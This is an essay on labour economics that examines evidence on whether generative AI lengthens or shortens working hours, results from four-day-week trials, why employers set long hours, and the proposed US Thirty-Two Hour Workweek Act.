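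Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. That is a reason for caution, although random assignment makes it harder to get a flattering result by choosing users who would benefit most. The bigger weakness is that the logs cover only Microsoft's programs, so they can't show whether anyone went home earlier or spent the saved time on a phone call or paperwork.

### Evidence that AI lengthens the day

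Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *AI and the Extended Workday*. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent accounts for a single day in 15-minute blocks. Their main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. They scored each occupation by how much generative AI could help with its tasks, then compared how working time changed across occupations from 2022 to 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

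People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours. Being in an occupation three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than one quarter, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. Over the full two decades, using a broader measure of AI, the difference in work was 2.25 hours, or 1.15 hours when Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time.

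They suggest that AI makes each hour of work more valuable, which is the substitution effect, and makes workers easier to monitor. Hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power.

The 3.75-hour estimate is probably too large to be the effect of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues measured whether an occupation could use AI rather than whether its workers did, and 2023 was very early in ChatGPT's adoption. Dillon and colleagues cite a finding that 41 per cent of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of that year. If the American share was similar and only users' hours changed, users would have had to work about nine hours a week longer on average, which seems implausible when many of them had barely tried the tool.

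Other changes, such as the fading of pandemic habits, could have lengthened the working day in office jobs between 2022 and 2023. Jiang and colleagues allowed for changes affecting whole industries and states, but not for every change affecting particular occupations. The Danish records also fit poorly with their result. If hours in the 11 exposed occupations had risen by a tenth, their share of all hours would have gone from 20 per cent to nearly 22. This doesn't refute the American finding, because the two countries differ, but diaries from 2024 and later would test it more fairly.

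### Work intensification

People can also do more within the same hours by taking on more tasks, working faster or pausing less. This is called work intensification, and a count of weekly hours does not measure it.

In *AI Is Increasing Workload, Not Reducing It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) saw workloads grow with AI use at an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the company on site two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed about forty people. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so", according to a passage quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026).

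Part of the reason was that AI let people work on several things at once. They would write code by hand while AI produced another version, or revive a task they had put off for months now that AI could handle it in the background. They felt they had a "partner". Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted these findings on his blog, recognised the effect from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

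This is the closest this section has to direct evidence for Altman's view that people with better tools find more to do. These employees revived old projects without being told to. But people at a small technology company usually know what gets them promoted, so they might not choose the extra work if their colleagues were also slowing down.

Ranganathan and Ye observed the process closely, but only at one company, in an industry known for long hours. Their published findings come from research still in progress and do not include a figure for how much longer anyone worked. The study had no similar company without AI for comparison, so it is hard to know how much would have changed anyway.

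The experiment with Copilot contradicts them on evening work, and some monitoring data from 2026 does too, though more weakly. ActivTrak (2026), which sells software for tracking what employees do on their computers, classed 75 per cent of the people who regularly used AI for tasks as having a healthy workload in the second quarter. The share was lower among occasional users and among the 2 per cent of employees who used AI most intensively. ActivTrak's data can't show whether AI improved anyone's balance, since people with manageable jobs may have more time to learn new tools. The company also decides what counts as healthy. Still, its data is consistent with both findings if moderate use relieves people and very heavy use doesn't.

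Vendors have also produced evidence on the other side. *The 4-day workweek died at some point in the 2020s* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by Owl Labs, a video-conferencing company, in which 74 per cent of employees said they did some kind of work on a typical Sunday. The company's chief executive said the four-day week had been "waved bye-bye". But "some kind of work" could mean reading one message, and some of these people take time off during the week in exchange. The question also doesn't isolate AI's effect.

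### How far AI has changed organisations

AI has mostly not changed how whole organisations work. A four-day week requires that kind of change as well as faster work by individuals. A clinic that closes on Fridays has to rearrange its appointments, and an office has to decide which meetings it can drop.

Gallup's figures are more useful here than a vendor's because Gallup randomly samples American employees, including those who never use AI. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, July 2026) reports that 47 per cent of employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 per cent a quarter earlier. In their own jobs, 52 per cent used AI at least a few times a year, but only 15 per cent used it daily. Daily use had risen to 16 per cent by August, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

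In organisations that had adopted AI, 65 per cent of employees said in May that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits lie mostly in individual tasks, not in wider workplace systems. Some of the other 86 per cent may have seen real changes without strongly agreeing. But if their workplace had reorganised enough to cut a day from the workweek, they would presumably have strongly agreed.

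People who use AI for more things are more likely to say it has improved their productivity. Among those with one or two uses, 45 per cent said so, compared with 90 per cent of those with seven or more. Kemp points out that this doesn't prove extra uses cause the gain, because people who find AI helpful will look for more to do with it.

About half of leaders use AI at least a few times a week, compared with roughly a quarter of employees who don't manage anyone, and leaders are more likely to call its effect on their productivity extremely positive. An executive who judges from personal experience could therefore overestimate how much time AI saves everyone else.

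### Fewer jobs instead of shorter weeks

If an employer leaves jobs unfilled because AI saves time, the remaining employees still work 40 hours a week. AI could then reduce the total amount of work, and Altman would still be right that the workweek does not get shorter.

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US suggests that this may have begun. It found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers created the gap by hiring fewer people, not by laying people off, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

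The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could also explain some of it, and the decline began in April 2023, when few firms had done much with generative AI. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It is a nonprofit that helps workers train for an AI economy, backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

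When employers stop hiring, they mostly shut out people looking for a first job, so young workers should feel the effect first. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of early-career Americans in occupations exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard wrote that this decline suggested generative AI might already be displacing entry-level jobs.

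They found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper in workplaces that had embraced chatbots. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff, including young staff, at much the same rate as those that didn't. This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the early part of the decline, though some firms may have held back on hiring before they adopted AI because they expected it to do the work later.

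Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues in which many firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported adopting generative AI but seeing only a limited effect on employment. Firms might not count jobs they never advertised as an effect of AI, though, so their answers could miss some of the lost hiring.

In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026, people in organisations using AI were more likely than others to report both increases and decreases in staff. According to Tom's Hardware, 23 per cent reported reductions, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. Big companies may be quicker both to buy AI and to restructure, so the seven-point difference doesn't measure how many jobs AI has removed.

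The evidence that AI has reduced jobs is therefore suggestive for young people and weak for everyone else. There is even less evidence that employers are using the time AI saves to shorten the workweek. The best candidate is a 22-minute drop in work outside normal hours among Copilot users.

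## What happens when employers adopt a four-day week?

Some employers have shortened the week without waiting for AI. In the largest trials, staff worked four to six fewer hours a week for the same pay and felt less burnt out, and about nine in ten employers planned to keep the shorter week. The average American worker saves less than an hour a week with AI, so these employers saved far more time than AI does, mostly by cutting meetings and low-value tasks. But the employers had all volunteered, and few measured output well. The trials are therefore better evidence of how people feel with an extra day off than of whether other firms could give them one without losing output.

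### How a trial works

Most of these trials follow a model called 100-80-100, in which staff get 100 per cent of their pay for 80 per cent of their hours and promise 100 per cent of their usual output. *The Four Day Week* (Schor, Fan and colleagues, 2022), a study of 33 companies based mainly in the United States and Ireland, reports that Charlotte Lockhart and Andrew Barnes designed the model. Lockhart and Barnes also founded 4 Day Week Global, which recruits employers for trials and coaches them.

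A trial usually starts with about two months of preparation. *The results are in* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) describes how employers in a British pilot looked for ways to save time. They held fewer and shorter meetings, copied fewer people into emails and set aside hours without interruptions. Workers at a craft brewery used timers to see how long each step of brewing took. Repair teams at a housing association planned their materials better, so they spent less time driving to the supplier.

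Each employer also decides how to give the time off. A video game studio closed on Fridays because its staff needed to be at work together. A marketing agency paired people with similar skills and gave them different days off, so that one of them was always available. A restaurant with a busy summer set its staff's hours to average 32 a week over the year.

Researchers survey staff just before the trial, halfway through and after six months. They email people directly and don't show employers individual answers. They also ask employers for figures such as revenue, resignations and sick days.

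### The largest study

The largest study of these trials, by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor, Orla Kelly and Guolin Gu, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. It covers 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. About 65 per cent of the employees were women, and most had degrees (Dolan, 2025, *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*).

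Nature Human Behaviour had rejected an earlier version in March 2024. Its reviewers objected that the study had no comparison group, so well-being might have improved over those months anyway. Fan and colleagues appealed and added a comparison group of 12 American companies that had attended an information session about the trials but hadn't joined one. The journal's *Peer Review File* contains the whole dispute.

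New Atlas' *Four-day workweek makes for healthier, more satisfied workers* reports that average hours fell from about 39 a week to 34 in the trial companies and hardly changed in the comparison companies. After six months, staff in the trial companies reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, though physical health improved least. Staff in the comparison companies reported no improvement on any of these measures.

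Fan and colleagues also gave the reviewers a breakdown by how much each person's hours had changed. The figures below are improvements relative to staff in the comparison companies.

| Change in a person's weekly hours | Burnout (1–5) | Job satisfaction (0–10) | Mental health (1–5) | Physical health (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 8 or more | −0.72 | +1.39 | +0.63 | +0.35 |
| Down 5 to 7 | −0.65 | +1.28 | +0.48 | +0.26 |
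| Down 1 to 4 | −0.55 | +1.09 | +0.43 | +0.26 |
| No change, or up | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.32 | +0.18 |

The people who cut their hours the most gained the most, but those whose hours didn't fall still gained more than half as much as those who cut a full day. Shorter hours therefore can't fully explain the gains.

Some of these workers may have fit their old hours into four days and enjoyed the extra day off. Others may have benefited from improvements unrelated to the length of the week, such as fewer pointless meetings. Fan and colleagues found that working for a company that had cut its hours was associated with better well-being, even among people whose own hours fell little.

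Staff in the trial companies may also have given overly positive answers, because they knew about the trial and many presumably hoped to keep their day off. Staff in the comparison companies thought they were filling in an ordinary well-being survey, so comparing the two groups can't remove this bias.

When a reviewer raised the possibility that people might exaggerate the benefits because they wanted to keep the four-day week, Fan and colleagues replied that people who want to keep it probably do benefit from it. They also pointed out that the answers weren't uniformly positive. Satisfaction with time rose by two points out of ten, while satisfaction with finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. The second reply is more convincing, because someone can love having Fridays off and still exaggerate the effect on her health.

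A cautious reader could compare the top and bottom rows of the table, since both groups were in trials and had similar reasons to exaggerate. The groups differ by about 0.3 points for burnout and half a point for job satisfaction. These effects are modest, but they exclude any benefit that a company-wide change brings to everyone.

People slept better, felt less tired and rated themselves as more capable at work, and these changes accounted for much of the improvement. After allowing for these and several other factors, Fan and colleagues still found that shorter hours went with less burnout and more job satisfaction. Because all of this comes from the same surveys, it's hard to tell which improvement caused which. People may, for example, sleep better because they are less burnt out.

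The improvements were still there 12 months after the trials began, although job satisfaction had fallen slightly. But these later answers came from the organisations that had chosen to continue, which were more than 90 per cent of the total.

Fan and colleagues accept that their results probably overestimate the average effect of a four-day week, because employers who expected it to work were more likely to volunteer. Fan told Dolan that the best design would randomly assign companies to a four-day or five-day week, and suggested that governments could offer tax credits to companies willing to take part. The government-backed pilots that OpenAI has proposed could use this design.

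### The British pilot, a year later

Lewis and colleagues followed 61 organisations with around 2,900 staff from June to December 2022. Two thirds of the organisations that gave their size had 25 employees or fewer.

Staff averaged 38 hours a week before the pilot and 34 at the end. The drop was only four hours because some employers cut less than a full day and some people still did a little work on the fifth. To produce as much in 34 hours as in 38, staff needed to produce about 12 per cent more per hour. A cut from 40 hours to 32 would require 25 per cent more, so the pilot was an easier test than a full one-day cut would have been.

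*Making it stick* (Pignon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 54 of the 61 organisations were still running the four-day week a year later, and at least 31 had made it permanent. Five had dropped it and two didn't reply. Just under 500 staff answered the surveys at all three points.

| Average score | Before | End of pilot | One year on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 38.1 | 33.8 | 33.1 |
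| Burnout (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Job satisfaction (0–10) | 7.19 | 7.88 | 7.62 |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.63 | 7.50 | 7.56 |
| Work intensity (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.53 | 3.39 |

The lasting rise in life satisfaction fits poorly with Altman's remark that "our expectations go up". Recipients in the cash experiment he helped fund soon lost their early gain in well-being, but the British staff were still about as satisfied with their lives after a year as when the day off was new. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and people who liked the new schedule were probably more likely to keep answering surveys.

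The work didn't become much more intense. At the end of the pilot, 62 per cent of staff said they were working faster, but their average score for intensity had barely risen, and a year later it was lower than before. People at one larger company, which seemed to have prepared little, said they struggled to get through their to-do lists. Some managers also worried that people had stopped chatting in the kitchen, and those in creative companies thought this might lead to fewer ideas.

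### Did output hold up?

The British pilot used revenue as a proxy for productivity because the employers didn't collect comparable data on what their staff produced. At the 23 organisations that supplied enough figures, revenue rose by an average of 1.4 per cent between the start and end of the pilot. British prices were rising by about 10 per cent a year at the time, so revenue probably fell slightly after inflation.

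Lewis and colleagues also report a much larger revenue rise of 35 per cent, from 24 organisations that compared the pilot with an earlier six-month period. For most, that period was the second half of 2021, when many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic. The four-day week is very unlikely to have caused a rise that large. Revenue also depends on prices, so it can go up while staff produce less.

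According to the summary of the British report, resignations "decreased significantly", by 57 per cent. Later in the report, Lewis and colleagues say they can't call the falls in resignations and absence statistically significant, partly because the numbers were small. One reason to trust the detailed results more than the summary is that Autonomy, one of the organisations behind the report, also helped run the pilot and advises employers on shorter weeks.

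Microsoft Japan announced an even more famous figure, a 40 per cent jump in productivity, after giving its staff Fridays off in August 2019. Schor notes in New Labor Forum that the experiment was designed to last only a month. Microsoft measured productivity as sales per employee and compared it with the previous August. One or two large contracts can change a month's sales, and salespeople may have negotiated them long before the experiment began.

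If each employee sold 40 per cent more in 20 per cent less time, sales per hour rose by 75 per cent (1.4/0.8 = 1.75). Shorter meetings and a long weekend couldn't plausibly raise them that much, so most of the increase must have had another cause.

The 2025 study didn't analyse company-wide productivity. The economist Pedro Gomes, who thinks rested people work more intensely and make fewer mistakes, said he would like more analysis of productivity, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. *Nelipäiväinen työviikko?*, a column from the Finnish economic research institute Etla, calls the research on the four-day week wretched.

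Fan says that about 90 per cent of companies kept the four-day week, which suggests they were satisfied with the results. This is probably the best evidence on output, since a firm that was losing money would have a strong reason to stop. It doesn't rule out a small drop in output, because an employer might accept a small loss to keep its staff happy, as one chief executive in the British pilot said he would.

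These trials also provide little evidence about AI. The British pilot ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so its employers had to save time in other ways. No published trial from 2026 appears to have given staff shorter hours in return for using AI. A useful trial would give AI tools to many firms, have a random half shorten the week, and measure output in both halves.

A new European project, Four4All, may improve the evidence on shorter weeks in general. It has data on around 390 firms and 12,000 workers from earlier pilots, and its researchers plan to study experiments that failed, according to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* (2026).

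### Jobs that need somebody present

A hospital has to staff every shift, so it can't make up for a shorter workweek by cutting meetings, as an office can. Suppose a ward needs two nurses at all times, or 336 hours of nursing a week. It can cover them with 8.4 full-time nurses working 40 hours, but needs 10.5 if they work 32. The ward has to hire 25 per cent more nurses even if they write up their notes faster, because two still have to be there at all times.

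A reviewer of the 2025 study similarly doubted that "working smarter" would do much for productivity in health care. Fan and colleagues replied that such employers also benefit because fewer people quit. Replacing a nurse is expensive, so the savings could pay for some of the extra staff, but a ward would already need very high turnover for them to cover the full cost.

Results were uneven at one large care company in the British pilot. Staff in its central departments took up the four-day week enthusiastically, but people at sites with strict minimum staffing levels often couldn't take their day off. The company called the day off "a privilege, not a right", and some staff resented colleagues who got it more easily. Recruitment improved a lot, though, and the company kept the policy.

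The best evidence on public services comes from Iceland, where Reykjavík's city council ran trials from 2015 to 2019 and the national government ran them from 2017 to 2020. The workplaces included offices, schools and hospitals. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review, counts about 2,500 staff in the trials and another 354 people in a comparison group. Staff reported less stress and a better balance between work and family.

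Iceland's trials cut the week only from 40 hours to 35 or 36, although people often cite them as proof that a whole country can adopt the four-day week. This cut of 10 to 12 per cent is about half of what a four-day week requires. The ward in the example would need just over nine nurses at 36 hours, which is far easier to arrange. Unions later negotiated shorter hours, or the right to them, for most Icelandic workers, but the cuts were generally much smaller than a full day.

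Fan says the gains in well-being didn't differ across industries or types of job. This is encouraging for people in practical jobs, but the data cover only employers who thought they could make a shorter week work. A hospital that had considered a shorter week and decided against it wouldn't be included.

### Employers that gave up

Safeguard Global, a company with about 1,000 remote staff in 78 countries, piloted a four-day week in 2023 and later abandoned it. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes what went wrong. Some people burned out from working longer days from Monday to Thursday to get Friday off. Others secretly worked on Fridays, and some who took the day off felt they were falling behind.

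Reynolds (2026), the chief executive of Safeguard Global, writes in *I tried a 4-day workweek at my company and it failed* that the four-day week failed only for some of his employees. Employees who worked longer days had ended up with something closer to a compressed week. The company now lets staff choose their own hours and judges them by results, such as customer satisfaction.

The employees who secretly worked on Fridays may have been competing with colleagues, as Ana and Ben are for one promotion, though Altman could cite them as people who would rather be busy. If Ana suspects that Ben is secretly working on Fridays, she has a reason to do it too, even if both of them would like the day off.

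One British consulting firm had a lawyer amend its contracts to guarantee the four-day week, and practised taking Fridays off before the pilot began. Other British employers made the free day depend on performance targets, or expected people to stay reachable. Pignon and colleagues found that staff benefited less from a day off they couldn't rely on, because they couldn't make plans for it. Some people at one company refused the four-day week because it came with closer monitoring of their work.

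A small British consultancy gave up the four-day week for a different reason. Its staff liked the shorter week and worked more efficiently, but clients still expected them to be available five days a week, as was usual in the industry. Managers also seem to have lost interest.

### What people did with the free day

Most people in the British interviews used their day off for what they called "life admin", such as shopping, medical appointments and repairs. This left the weekend free for things they enjoyed. Others spent the day looking after children, playing music or exercising. Few had taken up anything completely new, and the heads of two organisations were disappointed that so few of their staff volunteered.

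People in the pilot stayed fairly busy, as Altman would expect, and many were useful, at least to their families. But they did these things in time they used to spend working for their employer, and they were happier as a result. Even with the extra day off, 54 per cent still wanted more time for their hobbies, down from 87 per cent before the pilot.

Some people used the day off for other paid work. Several of the British staff told interviewers they freelanced. Workplace Insight's *Employees on a four-day week use their extra day off for housework* describes research at the University of Birmingham in which some people took extra jobs or ran side businesses, a few of which competed with their main employer. But Schor and colleagues report that staff in the American and Irish trials did not use the day for a second job.

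The interviews can't show how common freelancing was, because the participants weren't a random sample. Employers disagreed about whether to allow it. One non-profit's chief executive imagined its plumbers earning a bit more for their families, while a manager at an insurance firm banned second jobs because staff were supposed to use the day off to rest.

At the end of the British pilot, 96 per cent of staff preferred a four-day week. Lewis and colleagues asked them how much more a new job would have to pay before they would go back to five days, and Schor and colleagues asked some of the American and Irish staff a similar question.

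| Pay rise needed to return to five days | British pilot | American and Irish trials |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 46% | 32% |
| 26 to 50% | 29% | 42% |
| More than 50% | 8% | 13% |
| No amount would be enough | 15% | 13% |

A 40-hour week is 25 per cent longer than a 32-hour one, so someone who asks for a 25 per cent rise to return to five days wants her usual hourly pay for the fifth day. Someone who asks for more values the day off above that rate. About half of the British staff and two thirds of the others asked for more than 25 per cent. These answers come much closer to measuring how people feel about their last few hours of work than a survey about whether they like their jobs.

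Nobody had to turn down a real offer, so some of these answers may be exaggerated. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it, so before the trials, some participants might have answered like most workers in the surveys Bowles and Park cite, who preferred to keep their current hours and pay.

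## Who decides how long people work?

Altman explains working hours by what people want. But most employees take jobs whose hours employers, unions and governments have already largely settled. If that is the main reason people work 40 hours a week, AI could leave them richer and wanting more free time without shortening their hours. A new law could also shorten the week even if what people want stayed the same.

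### Jobs come with their hours attached

A worker faces an hours constraint if she can't work the number of hours she wants at her current hourly pay. She might want to work 32 hours a week at $30 an hour, but the firm offers that rate only for 40. In the United States, jobs with shorter hours have traditionally come without benefits or much chance of promotion.

Employers care about hours partly because some of their costs depend on how many people they employ. Suppose a firm needs 160 hours of work a week and pays $30 an hour. Training and health insurance cost another $200 a week for each employee, however long they work.

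| Staff | Wages | Training and insurance | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people, 40 hours each | $4,800 | $800 | $35.00 |
| 5 people, 32 hours each | $4,800 | $1,000 | $36.25 |
| 8 people, 20 hours each | $4,800 | $1,600 | $40.00 |

This firm pays less for one person working 40 hours than for two working 20 hours each, so it has a reason to offer only full-time jobs. These fixed costs give it less reason to refuse a 32-hour week, which would raise its costs by less than 4 per cent if hourly pay stayed the same.

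Juliet Schor, who has led much of the research on four-day-week trials, thinks health insurance is one of three reasons why American employers prefer long hours. *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an extract in Behavioral Scientist from her 2025 book, gives the other two. One is that someone with a single 40-hour job is easier to manage, because she would lose twice as much income if fired as someone who lost one of two 20-hour jobs. The other is that companies don't pay extra when salaried employees work longer, and 44 per cent of American employees were on salaries in 2022. Schor once estimated that moving from hourly pay to a salary adds a hundred hours or more to a person's working year, or about two a week.

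Evidence from Washington State supports the idea that employers set hours, but not that they always want long ones. *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024) used the state's records of pay and paid hours to follow people from one employer to the next, and ranked employers by how readily workers left other jobs to join them. The more attractive employers tended to offer longer hours, even after allowing for differences in pay and benefits. The results suggest that a mid-career worker would accept an extra hour for 50 to 60 per cent of her usual wage. If she earns $20 an hour, she would work the extra hour for $10 to $12, but her employer doesn't offer it.

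On average, people's hours were about 15 per cent away from their ideal, and they would have needed a 12 per cent pay rise to make up for the mismatch. The shortage of hours was worst in low-paid work, especially in shops, restaurants and hotels. Lachowska and colleagues conclude that jobs with long hours must be costly to employers, the opposite of what the table suggests.

Both could be right about different firms. A shop that can leave part-timers uninsured may pay less for two of them than for one insured full-timer. The state's records count only paid hours, so they would miss the unpaid evening work that Schor thinks salaried staff do. Some people may also have changed jobs for a better manager or better prospects and got the longer hours as a side effect.

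### Hours worked and hours wanted

A long-running survey of German households asks people how many hours they would work if they could choose, "taking into account that your income would change". Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025), in *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, compared the answers with the hours people actually worked. In 2019 the 8,388 full-time employees in their sample worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted 37.5. More than two thirds wanted fewer hours, and fewer than one in ten wanted more.

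These answers are more useful than the ones people give when asked how many days they would work at the same pay, because the Germans had to imagine earning less if they worked less. They count against Altman's explanation, since most of these people worked longer than they wanted to. But 37.5 hours is still much longer than a four-day week. The hours people wanted also showed no clear trend between 1985 and 2021, although Germany grew much richer, and Altman could fairly cite that as a case of expectations rising with income. The sample, however, leaves out part-time workers, who made up 26 per cent of German employees in 2019 and an average of 19 per cent over the whole period. It therefore probably misses some of the people who most wanted shorter hours and got them.

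The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Germany's official Mikrozensus survey asks people whether they would like to reduce their hours "with correspondingly lower earnings", and separately whether they would like to work more. About 90 per cent say no to both. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people answer this survey with their realistic plans in mind, while the household survey asks them to imagine a free choice. That is plausible, but with a gap this large, the two-thirds figure is best read as what people would like in principle.

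Jarosch and colleagues then estimated how much pay each person would give up to work the hours that a legal limit would allow. A 37-hour limit produced the largest gain, given as 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP in their revised abstract. Even a 32-hour limit did slightly better than the current 48-hour one. Weekly pay falls with hours here, unlike in the four-day-week trials. Graduates and high earners gain the most.

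Jarosch and colleagues at first left out everyone else who benefits from the work. When they added lost profits and tax revenue, and assumed that people would produce no more per hour, any limit below 43 hours did slight harm. When they assumed instead that shorter hours would make people considerably more productive, a 36-hour limit brought a gain of nearly 4 per cent of GDP. The case for the limit therefore depends on output per hour, which the trials measured badly.

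The American results are very different. In April 2024 Jarosch and colleagues asked similar questions of 1,434 full-time employees in the United States, who worked about 42 hours a week on average and wanted nearly 45. More than 40 per cent wanted longer hours at the same hourly pay, and a little over 20 per cent wanted shorter ones. Government surveys from 1985 and 2001 show a similar pattern. Jarosch and colleagues think tighter limits on hours are unlikely to make Americans better off.

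More than six in ten of the Americans surveyed weren't working the hours they would have chosen, which is hard to explain if the workweek reflects what people want. But most of them wanted more hours, as Altman would expect. He said people always want more, and many of these people evidently wanted more money. That doesn't mean they enjoy the work. A cashier may want 45 hours because 40 don't cover the rent, and a pay rise might suit her better than extra shifts. Respondents were also imagining a change to their own hours only, so the survey doesn't show how many would accept a limit that also applied to their rivals.

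### How 40 hours became the American standard

In the early nineteenth century, many American workers worked more than 70 hours a week. Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024) describes Robert Whaples's account of the long decline in working hours from days that ran from "first light to dark". Shorter hours were the labour movement's main demand for decades. In the late 1800s, when many people worked 12-hour shifts six or seven days a week, workers struck for the eight-hour day. The union leader Eugene Debs defended it as a matter of dignity in an 1890 essay.

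Some employers shortened the week without a law. In 1926, Ford became one of the first large American companies to give factory workers a five-day, 40-hour week (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*). Henry Ford argued that people with free time would buy more goods. He saw people's desire for more as a reason to shorten hours, since a family that works every day has little use for a car.

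In 1933, during the Depression, the US Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week, but it never became law. Five years later Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set the standard week at 44 hours and lowered it to 40 by 1940. The Act allows longer weeks but makes employers pay covered workers one and a half times their usual rate for each hour above the standard, so a worker on $20 an hour costs $30 for the forty-first hour.

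The American industrial week had already fallen to 48 hours by 1929, before the Act spread shorter hours to employers who would otherwise have held out. *Labor's Answer to A.I.?*, a union viewpoint published by Labor Notes, dates the last real reduction in hours to 1940. That is true of the legal standard, but the industrial week kept shrinking until about 1970 even though the standard stayed the same.

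### Why Europeans took more time off

Americans once worked shorter hours than many Europeans and were the first to adopt the five-day week. American and European hours diverged only around 1970. In testimony to a Senate committee, Schor (2025) calculated that the United States has used less than 8 per cent of its productivity growth since 1973 to shorten working hours. Britain used 13 per cent, while Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France used between 25 and 38 per cent.

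If AI raised output per hour by half, the length of the workweek would depend on how much of that growth Americans took as free time. A 40-hour week would shrink to about 39 hours if they took 8 per cent of it, and to a little over 35 if they took 30 per cent.

Americans have worked longer hours than Europeans for only about fifty years, so a national love of work is a poor explanation. In 2004 the economist Edward Prescott argued that the cause was taxes. Suppose an hour's work produces $50. A worker who loses 40 per cent of that in taxes on her income and spending keeps $30, while one who loses 60 per cent keeps $20 and so gives up less by staying at home. Higher taxes would normally also make her poorer, which is a reason to work more. But if the government spends the money on things she would have bought anyway, such as health care, that reason mostly disappears, while an extra hour of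 work still earns her less. Prescott found that taxes could account for most of the gap between the United States and the large European economies, provided that people respond strongly to take-home pay.

Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote argued in 2005 that individual workers respond far too weakly to taxes for taxes to explain the gap between American and European working hours. They attributed most of the gap to unions and regulation, including laws on holidays. They also argued that free time is worth more when other people have it. A week off in August is better if friends and family are off too, so a rule that gives everybody the same holiday can make people value time off more.

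Europeans have gained much of their extra time off as holidays, which laws and union agreements usually set, and this favours the second explanation. The United States is the only major country that guarantees no paid holiday, according to Bernie Sanders in his office's *Sanders Introduces Bill to Guarantee Paid Vacation for U.S. Workers* (2026). The time off Americans do have also overlaps less with other people's. Equitable Growth's *More Americans are working “strange” hours* describes research by Hamermesh and Stancanelli, which found that one in three Americans did some paid work at weekends and more than a quarter worked between 10pm and 6am. Both shares were much lower in France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

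Taxes may still matter. Countries with high taxes tend to have strong unions too, so a comparison of a dozen countries can't cleanly separate their effects. Neither explanation was meant to explain why the gap in hours per adult has narrowed since the 1990s. Both are hard to reconcile with Altman's forecast, since Germans presumably like to be useful as much as Americans do but ended up with much more time off.

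### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

Sanders and Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, want to lower the standard that Congress set in 1938. On 8 September 2026 they reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano first proposed in 2021. In his office's *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, Sanders presented the bill as a way to make sure the gains from AI reach working families.

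The bill would lower the weekly overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over about four years, starting at least six months after it became law. The 2024 version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, set the steps at 38, 36, 34 and then 32 hours. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. That would discourage them from offering a compressed week of four ten-hour days, which current federal law allows without overtime pay.

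Employers could not cut anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change. This protection oddly affects the incentive to shorten the week. Suppose, for example, that a worker now earns $800 for 40 hours.

| What her employer does | Weekly pay | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps things as they are today | $800 | $20.00 |
| Cuts her week to 32 hours | $800 | $25.00 |
| Keeps her at 40 hours, with overtime based on $20 | $880 | $22.00 |
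| Keeps her at 40 hours, with overtime based on $25 | $1,100 | $27.50 |

If the employer can keep treating $20 as her normal rate, keeping her for 40 hours costs less per hour than sending her home after 32. If $800 becomes her pay for 32 hours, overtime costs more per hour. The 2024 text doesn't make clear which applies. On the first reading, the law might bring many people a raise instead of a day off. Takano seems comfortable with either result, since his office's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026) promises workers more of their time back or more overtime pay. The 2024 text also forbids only pay cuts, so firms could apparently offer new staff less or limit later raises.

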